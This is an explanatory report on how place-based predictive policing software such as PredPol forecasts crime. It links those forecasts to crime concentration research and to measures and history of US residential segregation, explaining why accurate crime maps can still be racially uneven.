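# Residential segregation, crime concentration and racial disparities in predictive policing

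## Crime prediction by place and what a racially uneven map means

Place-based predictive policing uses software to forecast where in a city crime will occur, so that police can send patrols there. The software divides the city into small areas, uses records of past crimes to estimate how much crime each area will have over the next shift or day, and marks the areas with the highest estimates. Interest in the United States dates from the late 2000s. In 2009, the research arm of the US Justice Department paid seven agencies to develop predictive models, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank.

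PredPol, the best-known of these programs, used no information about race. Such a program can forecast correctly, meaning that crime turns up more often in the places it marks than elsewhere, and still mark mostly places where one racial group lives. In *Examining the Modeling Framework of Crime Hotspot Models in Predictive Policing*, Goodson and Hoyer-Leitzel (2021) criticize their fellow mathematicians for treating location as neutral when a person's location in a segregated city often reveals their race. If burglary clusters in a few neighborhoods where most residents are Black, a correct map of burglary will be racially uneven.

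Some officials and police leaders have promoted the software as a way to make policing fairer. Rashida Richardson of Northeastern University disputed this at a 2024 workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. According to the National Academies' summary, *Key Considerations for Predictive Policing Technologies* (2025), she argued that centuries of segregation have tied race to place, so data about places are also data about race. She also argued that police have spent more time in lower-income, non-white neighborhoods, and that their presence there generates stops, arrests and more crime data. Better records would address the second problem, but race would still be tied to place.

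Person-based predictive policing scores individuals by how likely they are to commit a crime or fall victim to one. In September 2026 Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a report from the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyze people's financial activity and pass the results to local police, who pull over drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. Place-based software marks blocks on a map without identifying individuals, and anyone who lives on those blocks or walks through them is exposed to the extra patrols. Officers decide what to do there, and past predictions can keep influencing them. At the workshop Elizabeth Joh of the University of California, Davis, described an officer who has seen many predictions for one part of town and keeps focusing on it even when no current prediction covers it.

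### From crime reports to boxes on a map

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) describes a working system in detail and tests it against human crime analysts in Los Angeles and Kent, England. Two of the seven researchers co-founded PredPol and three more sat on its board of advisors, which matters when interpreting the results.

When a target crime was entered in the police database, the system sent its date, time, type and address to a server, which mapped the address. In Los Angeles the targets were burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The software divided each police division into squares of 150 by 150 meters, about the size of a city block in the Foothill division. The National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025) describes them as 500-by-500-foot boxes. Early each morning the software re-estimated its parameters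 from the previous 365 days of reports, scored every square for each shift, and put the twenty highest-scoring squares on a map. Commanders printed the map for roll call, and officers went to the squares when they had time.

Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, told the workshop that this kind of tool used reported incidents and calls for service rather than arrests. That removes one source of error, since arrests depend heavily on where police already are, but it does not correct for differences in who calls the police.

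Other tools use more inputs. One added the season, the day of the week, holidays and sporting events. Risk terrain modeling uses physical features that attract crime, such as gas stations that stay open late. Jerry Ratcliffe of Temple University told the workshop about an algorithm that predicted victimization more accurately when race was included. Its designers required users to choose that option explicitly, and Ratcliffe knew of nobody who had. Extra inputs may matter less than one would expect, though. Ratcliffe cited a Swedish study in which they improved the forecasts, but past crime alone still did a good job.

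### Kernel density estimation and the self-exciting model

Kernel density estimation is the simpler way to turn points into a map. Picture each past crime as a small heap of sand, highest at the address and thinning out with distance. Where crimes lie close together the heaps pile up, and the height of the pile is the estimated risk:

risk(x, y) = Σ u(x − xₖ, y − yₖ; σ)

The sum runs over past crimes, with crime k at the point (xₖ, yₖ). The function u determines how each crime's contribution falls off with distance, and σ, the bandwidth, sets how far it spreads. Police then mark the places where the sum is highest. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (2011), smoothed burglaries in the San Fernando Valley of Los Angeles this way as one part of a larger model. A standard statistical procedure gave a bandwidth of about 300 meters, but 130 meters captured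 more crimes, because within a hundred meters a street of houses can give way to a commercial strip with no homes to burgle.

A plain density map gives last night's burglary the same weight as one from last spring. The self-exciting model adds time. Its builders borrowed it from seismology, where one earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks nearby, and burglary has a similar pattern: burglars go back to a house they have already robbed, or try the neighbors, because they know the weak points. In the 2015 version, the expected rate of crime in cell n at time t is

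λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the cell's long-run background rate, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in the cell, at times tᵢ. Each crime immediately raises the rate by θω, and this boost then decays, faster if ω is larger. Over time, the boost adds up to θ further crimes on average, so θ = 0.13 means that a hundred burglaries directly trigger about thirteen more. *Self-exciting point processes with spatial covariates* (2017) similarly distinguishes chronic hot spots, which the fixed background rate accounts for, from those that come from a burst of crime, which fade unless new crimes sustain them.

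Police reports don't record whether an earlier crime triggered a burglary, so the software has to estimate this along with μ, θ and ω. It starts with a guess at these three parameters and uses them to compute, for each crime, the probability that it came from the background and the probability that each earlier crime triggered it. It then recalculates the parameters from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the values barely change.

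An invented example shows how a recent crime can briefly outweigh a difference in background rates. Cell A has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, about seven a year, and cell B has 0.005, about two a year. With θ at 0.13 and ω at 0.5 per day, a burglary in B immediately adds 0.065 to its rate, bringing it to 0.07, well above A's. Three days later the boost has shrunk to about 0.0145, so B's rate is 0.0195, slightly below A's. A's rate then stays higher until another crime occurs in B, and any burglary in A widens the gap.

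The background rate changes little from day to day. It is roughly the number of untriggered crimes in the cell over the past year, divided by 365, so one more burglary raises it by less than 0.003, but the increase lasts a year.

The 2011 analysis attributed 706, or 13.1 percent, of the 5,376 residential burglaries in the San Fernando Valley in 2004 and 2005 to earlier burglaries and the rest to the background. Mohler and colleagues also compared the self-exciting model with a hotspot map that had no background term and counted only burglaries from the previous eight weeks. When each flagged a tenth of the area, the model's flagged area contained 660 of 2,627 later burglaries and the map's contained 547. The researchers attributed the difference to the map's lack of a background term. When they tuned the map, it performed best counting burglaries from the previous 39 weeks instead of eight.

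The resulting map changes slowly. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, Mohler and colleagues found that 97 percent of the model's boxes were in the same place the next day, 75 percent after fifteen days and 62 percent after thirty. The human analyst there, who tended to chase the latest reports, repeated 27 percent of the boxes the next day and 3 percent after a month. These figures make the model look more like a list of chronic hot spots with some turnover than the tool for following shifting hot spots that the 2015 paper describes. This matters a good deal when the map is racially uneven, because the people who live in flagged cells today are mostly the people who will live in them next month.

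### Accuracy, disparity, bias and discrimination

Accuracy is usually measured as the share of later crimes that fall inside flagged boxes. In Southwest, on days when officers did not have the model's map, its boxes contained 4.7 percent of crimes. The analyst's boxes contained 2.1 percent on comparable days, and boxes placed at random would have contained about 1 percent. In Maidstone, in Kent, the model's boxes contained 9.8 percent of crimes and the analyst's contained 6.8 percent, with boxes that covered about a thousandth of the land. A fair test required keeping the map from officers, because patrols that deter crime in flagged boxes make the forecast appear less accurate.

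Predictive policing looks much worse when measured by how often individual predictions come true. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), by the news outlet The Markup, examined 23,631 PredPol predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100, or under half a percent, matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift. An earlier Markup audit had found that PredPol's forecasts fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighborhoods.

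The trial results do not contradict this. At twenty boxes per shift and two shifts a day, Southwest had 4,680 boxes over 117 days. Only 46 crimes occurred in them, so at best about one box in a hundred had a crime in it. Burglary in any one shift is rare even on high-crime blocks, so a model can rank blocks fairly well while nearly every individual prediction is wrong. The Plainfield figure matters to an officer assigned to a box, but the ranking determines whose neighborhoods end up on the map.

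Both measures compare forecasts with recorded crime, which includes only crime that someone reported or an officer found. A forecast can therefore match police records and still miss crime that was never recorded.

A racial disparity is a difference between racial groups in police contact or exposure, whatever its cause. Exposure is the share of a group's residents who live in flagged cells. If 30 percent of a city's Black residents and 10 percent of its white residents live in flagged cells, that is a disparity even if every forecast is right.

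Bias is systematic error in the data or the predictions. Suppose Eastside and Westside each have 100 car thefts a year, and victims report 90 of them in Eastside but only 45 in Westside. Police records will then show twice as much theft in Eastside, and the software will rank Eastside's blocks too high.

Discrimination means treating people worse because of their race. A commander who is given twenty equally ranked boxes on a crime prediction map and sends patrols only to those in Black neighborhoods is discriminating, even if the map has no flaws.

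Any one of these can occur without the others. Bias can even shrink a disparity, if more crime goes unrecorded in the neighborhoods that the map already marks most. The unevenness also doesn't always run in the expected direction. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated both forecasting methods in Baltimore and found that in some cases they sent more officers to white neighborhoods. Not everyone would accept this vocabulary. Goodson and Hoyer-Leitzel use "racism" for policies and institutions that create unequal outcomes between groups, so by their definition a large disparity is itself the wrong, whatever caused it.

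### Place-based tools in 2026

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. It had already begun to sell other products. In 2022 it offered the police in San Ramon, California, three packages, and only the most expensive included automated patrol guidance. San Ramon chose the cheapest, which had no predictions. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to its own patrol platform. One of its executives told The Markup that SoundThinking had bought none of the crime prediction code.

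SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, a competing predictive policing company, in 2018. It still sells ResourceRouter, which it describes in its 2025 results as software that directs patrols and community anti-violence resources. Baltimore's police have used predictive tools since about 2018, according to Semsar and colleagues. In Newark, New Jersey, groups outside the police have also received risk terrain maps, and a housing organization used them to decide which vacant lots to build on first.

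It is hard to say how many police departments use forecasts now. Ferguson told the National Academies workshop that many early programs ended or changed form, while predictive analytics became a common part of everyday police systems. Jumana Musa of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers added that most organizations avoid the term "predictive policing" and talk about data analytics, intelligence-led policing or precision policing, so a department that rejects the term may still use forecasts to direct its patrols.

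## How concentrated crime is in small areas

Sending patrols to predicted locations makes sense only if crime is concentrated in few enough places for patrols to cover. *Hot Spots of Predatory Crime* (Sherman, Gartin and Buerger, 1989) found that crime was this concentrated in Minneapolis. The study matched a year of calls to the police, 323,979 in all, to the city's 115,000 addresses and intersections. Half of the calls came from 3 percent of those places. All reported robberies came from 2.2 percent, and all reported car thefts from 2.7 percent.

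Part of this concentration arises because robberies were rare, as Sherman and colleagues pointed out. Minneapolis had so few that even if each had happened at a different place, only 3.6 percent of the city's places would have had one. If they had been scattered at random, a few would have happened at the same address by chance, and the figure would have been about 3.5 percent. The actual figure was 2.2 percent, so some places did attract repeated robberies, but the result is much less dramatic when compared with 3.5 percent than it first sounds. Much of the later research left out this comparison, and criminologists were still arguing about it thirty years later.

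### The law of crime concentration

Early studies were hard to compare because some counted emergency calls and others counted crimes, some by address and others by street. Weisburd, in *The Law of Crime Concentration and the Criminology of Place* (2015), applied one method to eight cities. He counted written reports of nearly every kind of crime, from burglary and assault to graffiti, drug offenses and drunk driving, on each street segment, meaning both sides of a street between two intersections. Depending on the city, the 0.4 to 1.6 percent of segments with the most crime accounted for a quarter of the total, and the top 2.1 to 6 percent accounted for half.

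Crime was similarly concentrated in all eight cities, though they differed widely in other ways. New York has more than 8 million people, while Redlands, California, has about 70,000. The poverty rate was 30 percent in Cincinnati and 11 percent in Ventura. Tel Aviv is outside the United States. Weisburd proposed a "law of crime concentration" based on this similarity: for any one measure of crime and kind of small area, the share of places that accounts for a given share of crime varies only within a narrow range from city to city.

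The small cities were at the low end of the range. In Brooklyn Park, a suburb of Minneapolis, half of the crime occurred on 2.1 percent of street segments, compared with 6 percent in Cincinnati. Weisburd suggested this was because a suburb may have just a few dense streets, such as those with public housing, that account for much of its crime.

The data have some problems. Weisburd used cities whose records were available rather than a random sample. The counts leave out crimes at intersections, which made up a third of the total in Redlands and a fifth in New York. They also leave out calls that the responding officer didn't think worth writing up.

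Studies of more cities have since widened the range. Weisburd, Zastrow and colleagues (2024), in *Crime concentrations at micro places*, collected 49 estimates from 47 papers covering many regions of the world. In the median estimate, half of the crime fell on 4.5 percent of streets. The estimates ranged from 1.7 to 11 percent, with the middle half between 3.2 and 5.7 percent. A quarter of the crime fell on 1.25 percent of streets in the median estimate, with a full range of 0.4 to 3.4 percent and a middle half of 0.8 to 2.2 percent. Outside the United States, half of the crime fell on about 3 percent of street segments in Bogotá and about 7 percent in The Hague and in Belo Horizonte, Brazil.

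Hipp and Kim (2016), in *Measuring Crime Concentration across Cities of Varying Sizes*, pointed out that nobody had specified how narrow the range had to be. They studied 42 cities in southern California and found that the share of a given type of crime on the top 5 percent of street segments typically ran from about 15 percent in one city to about 90 percent in another. Their sample included many small cities, where a handful of incidents can change the share a lot. Still, half of the crime in the city at the top of the 2024 range is spread over more than six times as many streets as in the city at the bottom. A small minority of streets has most of the crime in every city that researchers have checked, but the claim that this minority is always about the same size is much weaker.

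Crime may not be unusual in being concentrated, either. Eck, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Compared to what?*, found that crime is about as concentrated among places as it is among offenders or victims. They also collected examples unrelated to crime, including a herd of Irish deer in which 3 percent of the males had 73 percent of the successful matings. If they are right, the law of crime concentration is one case of a very general pattern, and its existence doesn't reveal much about what causes crime. Police departments can still use the concentration of crime to choose where to patrol.

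### What chance alone would produce

Hipp and Kim give the example of a city with 100 street segments and 5 crimes in a year. The crimes can occur on at most five segments, so 5 percent of the segments hold all the crime wherever it occurs. Similarly, New York has about 120,000 segments and 300 murders a year, so a quarter of one percent of the segments would hold all the murders even if no two happened on the same segment.

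The problem remains when there are as many crimes as streets. If 100 crimes fall at random on 100 equally dangerous streets, on average about 37 streets get no crime, 37 get one, 18 get two and 8 get three or more. Those eight streets hold about 26 crimes, and 12 of the streets with two crimes hold another 24. So by chance alone, 20 percent of the streets hold half of the crime. Even with ten crimes per street, chance puts half of the crime on about 37 percent of streets instead of 50 percent.

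In their study of St. Louis, Levin, Rosenfeld and Deckard proposed leaving out streets that had no crime. This removes only some of the illusion, because in the example 20 of the remaining 63 streets, about a third, still have half of the crime.

Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020), in *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, built the correction directly out of random scatter. They took the actual number of crimes in a city, had a computer scatter them at random over the city's actual street segments many times, and recorded what share of segments it took, on average, to hold half of the crime. Then they subtracted the observed share:

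marginal concentration = share of segments under random scatter − share observed

In Chicago, half of all crime from 2001 to 2019 fell on 9.2 percent of segments, while random scatter would have spread it over 40.5 percent. The marginal concentration is therefore about 31 percentage points. For each type of crime in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia, Chalfin and colleagues found the following shares of segments holding half of the crime, with the share under random scatter in parentheses:

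| Crime | New York | Chicago | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crime | 4.5% (34.7%) | 9.2% (40.5%) | 8.2% (37.9%) |
| Larceny | 2.8% (23.7%) | 6.6% (30.6%) | 4.8% (27.1%) |
| Assault | 3.2% (18.4%) | 6.9% (32.2%) | 6.5% (26.7%) |
| Robbery | 2.5% (7.2%) | 5.9% (15.2%) | 3.6% (10.3%) |
| Car theft | 3.3% (4.8%) | 8.9% (16.7%) | 4.2% (8.2%) |
| Murder | 0.3% (0.3%) | 1.0% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.8%) |

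Larceny, assault and crime as a whole cluster far more than they would by chance. The distribution of murders hardly differs from chance, and Chalfin and colleagues judged robbery and car theft to be only slightly concentrated. The published version of their paper, *Measuring Marginal Crime Concentration* (2021), describes the overall pattern as "considerably weaker than has been documented."

This seems too harsh for robbery and car theft, because subtraction understates how concentrated rare crimes are. If New York's car thefts were distributed at random, half of them would fall on 4.8 percent of segments, so the difference could never exceed 4.8 points however tightly the thefts clustered. Measured as a ratio, the concentration is clearer: half of New York's robberies fell on about a third as many segments as expected by chance, and half of Chicago's car thefts fell on about half as many.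 Both crimes are still much less concentrated by this measure than crime as a whole, but the concentration isn't negligible, and PredPol was built to forecast car theft, among other crimes.

Murder is so rare that counts on single segments barely show a pattern, as Chalfin and colleagues acknowledged. In *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*, Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues tried a different correction on Chicago homicides, using squares 1,000 feet on a side. They assumed that each square has its own long-run homicide rate, estimated how those rates vary across the city, and measured concentration in the estimated rates instead of the raw counts. Raw counts for a single year put about 35 percent of homicides in the top 5 percent of squares. The corrected figure was about 15 percent, still three times what an even spread would give. So murder does cluster at the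 scale of a few blocks, even though single segments rarely have enough murders to show it.

A test of the law can look stronger than it is if it ignores chance. Haberman, Sorg and Ratcliffe (2016), in *Assessing the Validity of the Law of Crime Concentration*, split 17,918 Philadelphia street robberies by time of day, day of the week and season. In each split, the shares of blocks and intersections holding a quarter and half of the robberies closely matched Weisburd's ranges. But splitting the robberies into four seasons leaves an average of about 4,500 per season across 60,381 places. If those robberies were scattered at random, about 3.4 percent of the places would hold half of them, which is also within Weisburd's range. Robbery in Philadelphia does cluster, as the table shows, but matching the range is poor evidence of that clustering.

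### The same streets, year after year

Forecasting where crime will happen requires it to concentrate on the same streets from year to year. Some of the evidence for stability concerns only the percentage of streets that have half of the crime, which could stay the same even if the streets were different each year. In Seattle, for example, Weisburd found that the share of street segments with half of the crime stayed between 4.6 and 5.8 percent for 16 years, while the yearly number of incidents fell by more than 28,000.

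Weisburd, Groff and Yang (2013) used 16 years of Seattle crime records to sort more than 24,000 street segments into groups whose crime followed similar paths over time. One group, the chronic hot spots, contained 1 percent of the segments and 23 percent of the crime.

Crime in New York has stayed similarly concentrated. *Crime Hot Spots*, a report by Weisburd and Zastrow (2021) for the Manhattan Institute think tank, compared the city's street segments in 2010, 2015 and 2020. Crime reports fell by almost 19 percent over the decade, but 1.38 percent of segments accounted for a quarter of the crime in both 2010 and 2020. In the Bronx, almost half of the segments in that top group in 2010 were still in it ten years later, and another 45 percent had dropped only to the next group. Together, the two groups made up less than 6 percent of the city's segments.

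Long-lasting features of a street explain some of this concentration. Dense housing and shops attract crime year after year, and the street segment with the most crime in New York runs next to Macy's department store. A hot spot like that matters less for racial disparity in exposure than its crime count suggests, because a block of stores may have few residents.

Crime levels on individual streets change over time. Weisburd and Zastrow recount an earlier study that found crime in Seattle fell by almost a quarter between 1989 and 2002. The whole decline came from 14 percent of street segments. Most segments barely changed, and on about 2 percent crime rose by almost half on average. In St. Louis, Levin, Rosenfeld and Deckard found considerable year-to-year turnover in the 5 percent of segments with the most crime. Some turnover is inevitable because a street can reach the top 5 percent by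 chance one year and drop back the next.

Hipp and Kim proposed a test that luck of this kind can't inflate. It measures the share of this year's crime that falls on the 5 percent of street segments with the most crime last year. If all streets were equally dangerous, that share would be about 5 percent. When Chalfin and colleagues ran the test, the share was 51 percent in New York and about 36 percent in Chicago and Philadelphia. It ranged from 28 to 34 percent for robbery and from 14 to 19 percent for car theft. Even car theft was therefore about three to four times as common on last year's worst streets as it would be if it were spread evenly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is barely concentrated.

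For murder, the result was about 5 percent, no better than choosing streets at random. But the test isn't fair for murder because far fewer than 5 percent of segments have a murder in any given year, so the "top 5 percent" consists mostly of streets that had none.

Chalfin and colleagues object that the test combines how tightly crime clusters with whether the clusters stay in the same places. For a police department, that is an advantage, because a forecast depends on both. The test is itself a very simple forecast, which ranks streets by the previous year's crime.

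Such a simple list works because the differences between streets are large compared with the random variation in yearly counts. If a street averages 64 crimes a year and they occur independently, its yearly count will typically vary by about eight in either direction. A street that averages four might have two one year and seven the next. Last year's counts will almost always rank these two streets in the right order.

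Counts are much less reliable for a single rare crime. A street with one burglary last year and a street with none may well be equally risky, and finding out whether they differ takes several years of records or information from nearby streets. This is consistent with the San Fernando Valley burglary map, which improved with a longer record, and it explains why the self-exciting model depends so heavily on its background rate.

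### Quiet streets in high-crime neighborhoods

Crime looks more concentrated when it is counted by smaller areas. Schnell, Braga and Piza analyzed violent crime in Chicago from 2001 to 2014 and found half of it on about 5 to 7 percent of street segments, depending on the year, and in about 20 percent of neighborhoods. Differences between individual street segments accounted for half to two-thirds of the variation in violent crime, so a map of neighborhood averages would have missed most of it.

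Eck and colleagues found the same ordering in Cincinnati, which they divided into 71 neighborhoods, then squares 2,500 feet on a side, then 13,550 street segments and finally 115,769 addresses. Crime was more concentrated at each smaller scale, mostly because about 83 percent of the addresses had no crime, while every neighborhood had some. They concluded from their wider review that, among places with at least one crime, crime was no more concentrated in small places than in large ones. Even so, officers assigned to a whole neighborhood will spend most of their time on streets where little crime occurs.

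A neighborhood can have a lot of crime while most of its streets have little. In an invented example, Northside and Southside each have 100 streets. Eight streets in Northside and two in Southside have 50 crimes a year each, and every other street has two. Northside has 584 crimes a year, about twice Southside's 296, and will probably have a bad reputation, but 92 of its streets are as safe as an ordinary street in Southside.

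Weisburd and Zastrow found a similar pattern in the Bronx. When they mapped its street segments for 2020, the ones with the most crime were often right next to segments with little or none. Hot spots were much more common in the southwest of the borough, but even there most segments were not hot spots. They argue that it is misleading to call a whole neighborhood a crime hot spot.

This street-by-street variation matters for predictive policing software because its boxes are small. PredPol's boxes were only a little longer than the average street segment in the large American cities that Weisburd studied (118 to 136 meters). A box can therefore cover one high-crime block and leave out the next, so people who live around the corner from each other can differ in exposure even though census figures would describe them the same way.

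Crime is less concentrated on particular streets in the neighborhoods with the most crime. In Chicago, Chalfin and colleagues found that a quarter of the crime in Albany Park, on the North Side, fell on 0.4 percent of its street segments, compared with 14.2 percent in Austin, on the West Side. Some of that difference comes from chance, which makes crime look more concentrated where there is less of it. But when they corrected for this and looked at the streets that hold half of the crime, overall crime was still less concentrated in the highest-crime police precincts. They interpret this to mean that every community has a few very bad streets, and that high-crime communities also have many moderately bad ones. A map that covers the same share of local crime in both neighborhoods therefore has to mark a much larger part of Austin than of Albany Park.

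## How residential segregation is measured and how much lies within one city

If every group were spread across a city in the same way, any set of blocks marked on a crime map would contain the same share of each group's homes. The city's level of segregation therefore limits how much that share can differ between groups.

### The dissimilarity and isolation indexes

The dissimilarity index dates from a 1955 proposal by Duncan and Duncan, according to *How Segregation Patterns Affect the Availability of Fair District Plans* (2022). For Black and White residents it is

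D = ½ Σ |bᵢ/B − wᵢ/W|

Here bᵢ and wᵢ are the numbers of Black and White residents in neighborhood i, and B and W are the totals for the whole town. D is 0 if every neighborhood has the same share of the town's Black residents as of its White residents, and 1 if no neighborhood has both Black and White residents.

Take an invented town with 1,000 Black and 2,000 White residents:

| Neighborhood | Black residents | White residents | Share of all Black residents | Share of all White residents | Difference |
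|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 600 | 200 | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| East | 200 | 400 | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| South | 100 | 600 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| West | 100 | 800 | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

The differences add up to 100 percentage points, and D is half of that, or 0.5. Half of the Black residents would have to move for the two groups to be spread in the same way, with 200 going from North to South and 300 from North to West. No one would move into North in exchange, so its population would fall from 800 to 300.

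D is also the percentage of Black residents who live in neighborhoods where they are overrepresented, minus the percentage of White residents who live in those same neighborhoods. In this town the only such neighborhood is North, which has 60 percent of the Black residents and 10 percent of the White residents, a gap of 50 points. No other choice of whole neighborhoods gives a larger gap, which is why D limits how uneven a police map can be. *Metropolitan Segregation* (Logan and Stults, 2021) at one point describes D as the percentage of a minority group living where it is overrepresented. That isn't quite right, since in this town that percentage is 60 and D is 50.

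The isolation index is the percentage of Black residents in the neighborhood where the average Black resident lives:

isolation = Σ (bᵢ/B) × (bᵢ/tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the neighborhood's total population. In the example, 60 percent of Black residents live in North, which is 75 percent Black, and the rest live in neighborhoods that are 33, 14 and 11 percent Black. The weighted average is 54 percent, in a town that is 33 percent Black.

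Isolation depends on the relative size of the two groups, but D does not, as Howard University's *The Dissimilarity Index as a Tool for Accountability in Ending Racial Segregation* points out. If the White population of every neighborhood doubled, D would still be 0.5, while isolation would fall to 41 percent. In 2020, the Newark metropolitan area had a higher D than that of Jackson, Mississippi (0.77 against 0.55), but lower Black isolation (56 percent against 67 percent). If patrols were sent to a typical Black resident's neighborhood, a larger share of the residents there would be Black in Jackson than in Newark, even though the two groups are spread more evenly across Jackson's neighborhoods.

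Neither index depends on which neighborhoods are next to each other, so both would stay the same if North and West traded places. The layout can still affect a crime map, because kernel density estimation spreads the risk from each crime over a hundred meters or more, sometimes across the boundary between two neighborhoods.

### Smaller areas give higher values

East adds nothing to D in the example because a fifth of each group lives there. Suppose a railway runs through East, with 180 Black and 100 White residents on one side and 20 Black and 300 White residents on the other. If the two sides count as separate neighborhoods, the shares of the two groups living on each side differ by 13 points, and D rises from 0.5 to 0.63 even though nobody has moved. Splitting an area can raise D or leave it unchanged but never lower it, because differences in opposite directions cancel out when areas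 are combined.

Logan and Parman (2025), in *Racial Residential Segregation in the United States*, calculated the dissimilarity index (D) between Black and White residents for the whole country in 2020 using four sizes of area. The index was 0.24 using states, 0.42 using counties, 0.59 using census tracts (typically 3,000 to 5,000 residents), and 0.67 using census blocks.

*Do measures matter?* found the same pattern within 231 American metropolitan areas. Tracts gave about the same values as neighborhoods with a 2,000-meter radius, and neighborhoods with a 500-meter radius gave higher values. The metropolitan areas ranked in much the same order across these sizes, so a tract-based D is a good guide to which areas are more segregated, but it probably understates segregation at the scale of a 150-meter patrol box.

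Some of the increase at small scales is due to chance, much as chance makes rare crimes look concentrated. If people in a large city that is one-fifth Black were assigned at random to blocks of ten, some blocks would have no Black residents and others four or five, and D would be about 0.30 even with no segregation. With random tracts of 4,000 people, D would be about 0.02. Block counts from the 2020 census also contain errors because the Census Bureau added random noise to its published figures to protect people's privacy. *Assessing the Impact of Differential Privacy on Measures of Population* (2022) examines this method.

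A 1958 Census Bureau manual told people drawing census tract boundaries to group residents of similar race or nationality where practicable. Logan and Parman note that this tends to raise the dissimilarity index (D).

### Levels and trends in the United States

Logan and Stults used tracts to measure segregation from White residents in every American metropolitan area with available data. Their averages give more weight to areas where more of the group lives:

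| Group | D, 1980 | D, 2020 | Isolation, 1980 | Isolation, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.73 | 0.55 | 61% | 41% |
| Latino | 0.50 | 0.45 | 38% | 45% |
| Asian | 0.40 | 0.40 | 18% | 25% |

Demographers usually call a D of 0.6 or more very high and 0.3 to 0.6 moderate. Black residents are still more segregated than Latino and Asian residents, but only their D has fallen a lot. Logan and Stults estimate that, at the recent pace, it would reach the Latino and Asian levels around 2050. Latino and Asian isolation rose because both populations grew, even though their D fell slightly or stayed the same.

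As Black isolation fell, the Latino share of Black residents' neighborhoods grew more than the White share. The average Black resident's tract was 31 percent White in 1980 and 34 percent White in 2020, while its Latino share rose from 6 to 17 percent. The White share changed little, even though Black and White residents were more evenly spread by 2020, because White residents had become a smaller part of the metropolitan population.

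Segregation varies widely around the national average. Among the 50 metropolitan areas with the most Black residents, D ranged in 2020 from 0.37 in Las Vegas to 0.77 in Newark, with Milwaukee, Detroit, New York and Chicago all above 0.7. Kansas City had one of the larger declines, from 0.78 in 1980 to 0.52 in 2020. Segregation is generally higher where Black residents make up more of the population. In metropolitan areas less than 5 percent Black, average D fell from 0.56 in 1980 to 0.34 in 2020, while in areas more than 20 percent Black it fell by only 0.02 between 2010 and 2020.

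Comparable figures are harder to get in many other countries. For example, *Inequality and income segregation in Brazilian cities* notes that developing economies have less data on race for areas as small as census tracts.

### How American neighborhoods became segregated

In 1900 many Black city residents lived in clusters on side streets and alleys within White districts. *From Side Street to Ghetto* (2024) followed 134 cities from 1900 to 1940 and found that these clusters disappeared while large Black zones grew. The trend was similar in the North and the South.

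As Black families moved into cities, White residents used institutions and violence to keep them out of White neighborhoods, according to Carlson, Logan and Won in *The Changing Spatial Pattern of Metropolitan Racial Segregation, 1900-2020*. Covenants in property deeds barred owners from selling or renting to Black people, and courts enforced these covenants until the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that they could not.

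Federal housing programs added to the separation. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation drew maps that graded neighborhoods by lending risk and colored the lowest grade red, which is the origin of the word "redlining." *Dividing Lines* (Monarrez and Schönholzer, 2021) cites research that found the maps reduced homeownership and house values and increased segregation in later decades. By 1960 the Federal Housing Administration and the GI Bill's loan guarantee for veterans had together backed more than 10 million homes. Carlson and colleagues describe how both programs denied loans to Black borrowers and favored racially uniform communities, especially in the suburbs.

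Local governments use zoning to control what owners may build where. Chicago placed industrial zones disproportionately in neighborhoods where racial minorities lived, according to research that Monarrez and Schönholzer cite. Many suburbs restricted apartments and other dense housing, which kept out households that could not afford a detached house.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed many discriminatory practices by lenders, real estate agents and government agencies. Its effect was largest in the South, where many Black Americans moved after it passed, according to Brookings' *Neighborhood segregation persists for Black, Latino or Hispanic, and Asian Americans*. But Logan and Stults point to studies in which minority home seekers still receive worse treatment than comparable White ones, and enforcement mostly depends on victims documenting the discrimination and suing. White households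 rarely move into minority neighborhoods, so integration depends mainly on minority households moving into White neighborhoods. Some White residents then leave.

Income differences matter too, because better-off households can afford more neighborhoods. In *Metropolitan racial residential segregation in the United States*, Crowell and Fossett (2022) rewrote D as a difference between the average neighborhood outcomes of White and minority households. This let them separate the effect of group differences in resources, such as income and education, from the effect of any differences in where White and minority households with the same resources live. Differences in resources explained more of Latino and Asian segregation than of Black segregation. For all three groups, though, the second effect was larger, and it mattered most in highly segregated metropolitan areas.

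### Segregation between municipalities

The figures so far cover whole metropolitan areas, which can include more than a hundred cities and towns. Some segregation is between neighborhoods in the same city or town, and some is between cities and towns, when one is mostly Black and the next is mostly White.

New York is a simple example, with school districts in place of municipalities. Monarrez and Schönholzer found that the metropolitan area is 16 percent Black, but the average Black resident lives in a school district that is 25 percent Black and on a census block that is 49 percent Black. Of the 33-point gap between 16 and 49 percent, 9 points come from differences between districts and 24 from differences among blocks in the same district, so a little over a quarter of the segregation lies between districts.

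D does not divide up this neatly, so Carlson and colleagues used another index, Theil's H, for their study of American metropolitan areas from 1900 to 2020:

H = Σ tₘ(E − Eₘ) / (E × T)

Here tₘ is the population of neighborhood m and T is the population of the metropolitan area. E measures how mixed the whole area is. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, E is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero if only one group is present and highest if the groups are equal in size. Eₘ is the same quantity for neighborhood m. H is therefore 0 if every neighborhood is as mixed as the whole area and 1 if every neighborhood has only one group.

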